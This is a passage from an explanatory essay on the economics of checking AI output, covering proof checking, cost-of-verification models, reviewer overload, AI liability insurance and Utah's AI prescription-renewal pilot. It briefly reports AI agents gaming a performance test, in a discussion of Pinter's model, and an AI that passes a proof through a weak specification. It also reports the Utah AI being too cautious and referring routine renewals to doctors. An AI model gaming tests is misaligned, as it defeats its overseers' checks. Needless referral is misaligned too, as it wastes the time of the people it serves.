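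People still have to decide whether never crashing is the property they need, because a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, an image library that returned a blank picture every time could satisfy this property. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, or differences between the model and a real computer.

A similar problem arises when AI writes both the claim and the proof. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the AI proves that the result is always in order. A program that returns an empty list passes, because the claim doesn't require the result to contain the original items. A proof checker can't detect the omission, but a person who reads the one-line claim might.

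In *Updates*, the pseudonymous developer gasstationmanager (2026) warns that people new to Lean may trust an AI's proof too readily because it compiles. The developer proposes keeping the claims in separate files and using software to confirm that the AI proved exactly those claims. Anthropic did something similar when a team of AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. Lean checked the proof, and another program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's standard mathematics library.

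That library already had a trusted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. A firm that wants proofs about its own payment software has to write the statements itself, and someone who understands payments has to read them. Reading the statements takes far less time than reading the proofs, and it needs repeating only when the requirements change. But the requirements for most of the work people check can't be stated formally. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a sensible sales forecast, so a proof checker can't replace the person who reads the work.

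## How the cost of checking decides where AI is deployed

A firm can check all of its AI's output, none of it, a random sample, or only the outputs that look doubtful. The cheapest choice depends mainly on how much an undetected error costs.

Suppose an AI system with 98% accuracy produces 10,000 outputs a month, 200 of them wrong. Each check costs $5, and checking catches 80% of the errors in the outputs checked. Each repair costs $20. Selective checking covers 49% of outputs, as in Ahuja's test on financial documents, and those outputs contain 80% of all errors. The table shows the total monthly cost of each policy.

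| Loss per undetected error | Check everything | Check nothing | Check a random 5% | Check selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $61,200 | $40,000 | $41,060 | $41,460 |
| $500 | $73,200 | $100,000 | $98,660 | $63,060 |
| $1,000 | $93,200 | $200,000 | $194,660 | $99,060 |

The cheapest policy depends on the cost of an undetected error, because errors cost more to find in some outputs than in others. Catching and repairing one error costs about $211 among the doubtful outputs and about $817 among the rest, where fewer than 1% are wrong. By the break-even rule, the firm should check nothing if an undetected error costs less than $211, everything if it costs more than $817, and only the doubtful outputs if the cost is in between.

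Checking a random sample is never the cheapest policy, but it would reveal a rise in the error rate. At a loss of $200 per error, it costs $1,060 a month more than checking nothing. If the error rate rose to 5%, the firm would typically find 20 errors in the sample instead of eight, so it would probably notice. At that rate, checking nothing would cost $100,000 a month and checking everything $78,000. Switching to checking everything one month sooner would therefore save $22,000, enough to cover the extra cost of sampling for more than 20 months.

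The firm could also have people do the work instead of AI. Suppose this costs $7 per output and 0.2% of the outputs are wrong. If each error costs $1,000, the total is $90,000 a month, slightly less than under any of the AI policies, even though the table includes no cost for the AI itself. If each error costs $500, the total is $80,000, and AI with selective checking is cheaper. If a check cost $3 instead of $5, AI would also be cheaper at $1,000 per error, because the total with every output checked would be $73,200. Cheaper checks can therefore make AI worth using for work where errors are expensive, even if the AI gets no better.

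### A race between two costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. For each task, it compares the cost of having AI do the work with the cost of having a person verify the result. Firms automate a task when AI costs less than human labour, and they can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a budget that depends on what is at stake.

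| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than people | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| People are cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power moves tasks into the top row. Verification costs fall more slowly, if at all. In the model, the cost of verifying a task is

wage × feedback delay / experience

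The feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience is the checker's accumulated skill. Catalini and colleagues worry that this skill will shrink, because people learn to check work partly by doing junior jobs that AI is taking over. If experience halves and wages stay the same, verification costs twice as much.

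In the MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles fell by around 16%. This fits the prediction, but a shortage of experienced checkers would take years to appear.

The model predicts that firms will drift towards using AI without checking its work, because they often bear only part of the harm from its errors. Suppose each undetected error in the 10,000 outputs does $1,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $200 and its customers bear the rest. Checking nothing is then the cheapest policy for the firm, at $40,000. But it costs the firm and its customers $200,000 in total, more than twice the $93,200 that checking everything would cost. If many firms do this, Catalini and colleagues expect a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is worth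 little.

### Whether verification has to stay human and expensive

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes the time it takes to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". In the paper's formula, however, better training and tools that reveal mistakes sooner both make verification cheaper, and the paper treats mathematical proofs as easy to verify. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that high verification costs discourage firms from buying work from AI agents. But it adds that if work is hard to verify only because nobody has invested in tools for evaluating it, the obstacle should shrink as the tools improve.

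AI can also do some of the checking cheaply. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to select the best of several answers for $1.44 or $3.92 per task, depending on the model. Human review in the GDPval study cost $86 per task, though the tasks were different. Selecting the best answer doesn't establish that it is right, and the system's checks can miss errors that the answers share.

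Catalini and colleagues call AI checking AI a source of false confidence, for the same reason. They represent shared errors by a penalty, which they assume is much larger than one but don't measure. In Cho and Sun's experiment, repeated approval by a second model removed few of the remaining errors. This suggests that the problem is real, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty should be for other pairs of models.

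The feedback delay is a doubtful measure of the cost of checking. A radiologist can read a mammogram in under a minute, but it may take two years to learn whether the reading was right. Catalini and colleagues would reply that remaining responsible for the reading during those two years is also a cost. But that cost may be small when little is at stake, even if the delay is long.

I most doubt the model's assumption that only verifiable AI work is productive and the rest is waste and risk. A firm that checks none of its 10,000 outputs still gets 9,800 correct ones, and if each error loses it $200, checking none is its best policy. So leaving AI work unchecked isn't necessarily reckless. The prediction of harmful drift is most convincing where other people bear the losses and errors take a long time to surface. Even there, drift isn't inevitable, since reviewers at the software firms in the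 Harvard study asked for more changes after their firms adopted agents.

Extra verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, according to the model in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, AI agents spend some of a firm's computing capacity on something its owners don't want, such as gaming a performance test. Firms can pay for verification that discourages this. But if they all pay for it, their AI does more useful work, they compete for people to work alongside it, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which weakens the agents' incentive to do it, because they care partly about profit. However, Pinter finds that shifting some spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off.

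### When volume outgrows the reviewers

When checking costs much more than producing, cheaper production hardly increases the amount of checked work. Suppose an AI system produces candidate designs for $1 each and an engineer checks them for $99 each. A $10,000 budget covers 100 designs. Making production free raises this to 101, while halving the cost of checking raises it to 198. *NOVA* (2026) derives the same result for scientific discovery, showing that the speed of verification limits the rate of discovery if verification is much more expensive than generation.

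The firm in this example can stop producing designs when the budget runs out. A patent office or a journal can't easily stop other people from sending it work. Naito expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, either a queue builds up or reviewers spend less time on each submission.

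Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications a month, 10% of them bad, and has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time to check them. An hour's review catches 80% of the bad ones, so 20 get through. AI then triples the number of applications and halves the share that are bad. If the agency keeps reviewing each one for an hour, its backlog grows by 2,000 a month. If it cuts each review to 20 minutes, reviewers might catch about 42% of the bad ones, assuming each extra minute of review catches less than the one before. About 88 bad applications would then get through each month, more than four times as many as before, even though the applications are better on average.

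There is some evidence that reviewers do worse with less time. Naito cites research on American patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

The number of errors can increase even when reviewers keep up. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If the agency used to approve 20 harmful products out of 1,000 applications, it now approves 30 out of 3,000. Naito argues that when errors can do severe harm, the absolute number of failures is what matters. But the number of useful products may also have tripled, and an agency that counted only failures would do best by approving nothing. Whether the public is better off depends on how much good the extra products do.

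Some evidence suggests that AI is overwhelming reviewers. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting, but one month could be an anomaly. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much each person can submit and making people wait longer before submitting more documents or longer ones. In simulations based on assumed growth rates, these measures delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The argument assumes compound growth, which can't continue forever. It also applies only where outsiders control the volume of work, so it doesn't cover a hospital that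 uses AI on its own patients' scans.

### Who pays for the checking

Often one person saves time by using AI and another spends time checking its work. Suppose a junior analyst drafts a report with AI in one hour instead of three and sends it on without reading it carefully. At $40 an hour, this saves $80. If a senior colleague then spends an extra hour on the report, at $120 an hour, the firm loses $40 overall. A survey that asked only the analyst would record a large gain because it would miss the senior colleague's extra hour.

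Skipping a check becomes more wasteful as the number of recipients grows. If an employee skips a 15-minute check of a summary and sends it to 12 colleagues who each do the same check, the firm spends three hours on checking instead of 15 minutes. If the colleagues assume that the sender has checked it, nobody does, and they bear the consequences of any errors.

*AI Debt* (2026) calls the accumulated work of checking and fixing AI output a debt, which often falls on someone other than the person who created it, such as a judge, teacher, reviewer or client. It proposes that firms keep a register of this unfinished work, run automatic tests on citations, and give recipients certain rights. A right to send back anything the sender hasn't checked seems a sensible place to start, since it returns the work to the person who can most easily prevent it.

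In 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that contained fabricated citations and other AI errors. The opposing lawyers found the mistakes, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Opponents may be unusually good at finding errors, because they work independently and gain from finding them. But their client may have to pay for the time, and a court can't count on every opponent being so thorough.

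### Paying someone else to bear the risk

A firm that can't afford to check everything can instead pay someone to cover the losses. This is easier to buy for some AI systems than it was two years ago:

- In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy developed by the specialist firm Armilla. March (2025), in *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond*, reports that it can pay damages and legal fees when a faulty AI tool, such as a chatbot, harms customers or third parties.
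- In July 2025, the startup AIUC announced that it would tie insurance for AI agents to a safety standard. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can require companies to take certain steps to become certified.
- In October 2026, the startup Harbor raised $10 million. It plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

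Meanwhile, many ordinary insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these clauses. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Many may therefore have less protection than they think.

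Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points out that one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims, and that insurers have little history for estimating the losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. On average, it pays $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $2 million in a year. If all the firms use the same model and one fault hits them all, it has a 1% chance each year of paying $100 million and otherwise pays nothing. The average is still $1 million, but a small insurer could not survive a $100 million loss.

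Insurance spreads the losses from AI errors but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors. If a firm's AI causes an average of $40,000 of losses a month, an insurer that covers them all has to charge more than that to stay in business. The firm is protected from an unusually bad month, but its average cost falls only if the insurer or supplier also helps it prevent errors.

A guarantee can even lead to less checking. With a $500 loss per error, the firm in the first example should check selectively. If the supplier agrees to refund $450 of each loss, the firm loses only $50 per error and should check nothing. The supplier now has a reason to improve the model, which may be a better use of money than having every customer check its output. But the guarantee also has to cover harm to the firm's customers, or they will bear the losses from errors the firm no longer catches.

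The buyer also has to be able to collect on the guarantee. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which a company blames an AI agent's developer, and the developer says the company set the agent up wrongly. A guarantee is worth more if both sides have agreed in advance what records would settle such a dispute.

Catalini and colleagues expect suppliers to compete on how much liability they can take on, which they call "liability-as-a-service". They think a few firms with enough capital to cover large losses could end up controlling the business.

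### Relaxing the checks as a record builds up

Utah is testing a way to reduce human checks in stages. In early 2026, it began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the system covered 192 drugs.

In each category of medicine, a doctor reviews the first 250 prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI before it handles any alone. After that, doctors review a random 10%, according to Fortune (2026). HLTH (2026) describes a third stage with random audits and says Doctronic must report to the state monthly. The company also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

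Much of the cost of an AI prescription-renewal service would come from having doctors check its work. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients pay $4 per renewal, which Doctronic says covers identity checks and retrieving medical records. If a doctor's review cost $20, reviewing every renewal would raise the cost per renewal to $24, while reviewing 10% would raise the average to $6.

If doctors noticed every error and found none in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.2%. But if the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 2,000, there would still be an 88% chance that the first 250 contained none. Separate reviews for each category help, because a good record with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence of safety with antidepressants. The harm an error could cause also matters. The programme removed several drugs after safety concerns, including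 one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told the newspaper that the AI had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. These referrals take doctors' time for renewals the AI could have approved, so a programme should count them as well as errors when deciding whether to relax its checks.

The evidence has not persuaded everyone. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board wanted the pilot stopped. By October, the state had expanded its AI pilots, and health systems including Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

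A firm can set its own rule for relaxing checks. If it has no reliable way to pick out doubtful outputs and each undetected error costs $500, it should stop checking everything once it is confident that fewer than 1.3% of outputs are wrong. If its checkers catch 80% of errors, about 290 checks in a row that find no errors would make it 95% confident of that. It can then check a random sample, and go back to checking everything if the sample contains too many errors.

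A model update makes part of this record out of date. The firm still knows what errors cost, how often its checkers notice them and which documents are difficult. It no longer knows the error rate, and the confidence scores may mean something different. Starting over would be wasteful if the new version is similar to the old one, but relying on the whole record would be risky.

The firm can often find out cheaply how much an update has changed the model's outputs. Suppose it has kept 1,000 outputs that people have checked, along with the original documents. It can run the new version on those documents and use software to compare the results. If 960 are identical, people need to check only the 40 that differ, which costs $200 instead of $5,000. This works well for extracted figures and categories, but poorly for summaries, because the wording will change even if the meaning doesn't. It also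 can't detect errors that checkers missed the first time, or mistakes on new kinds of document, so the firm should check a larger sample of current work for a while after the update. The firm has to know when the model has changed to do any of this, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates.
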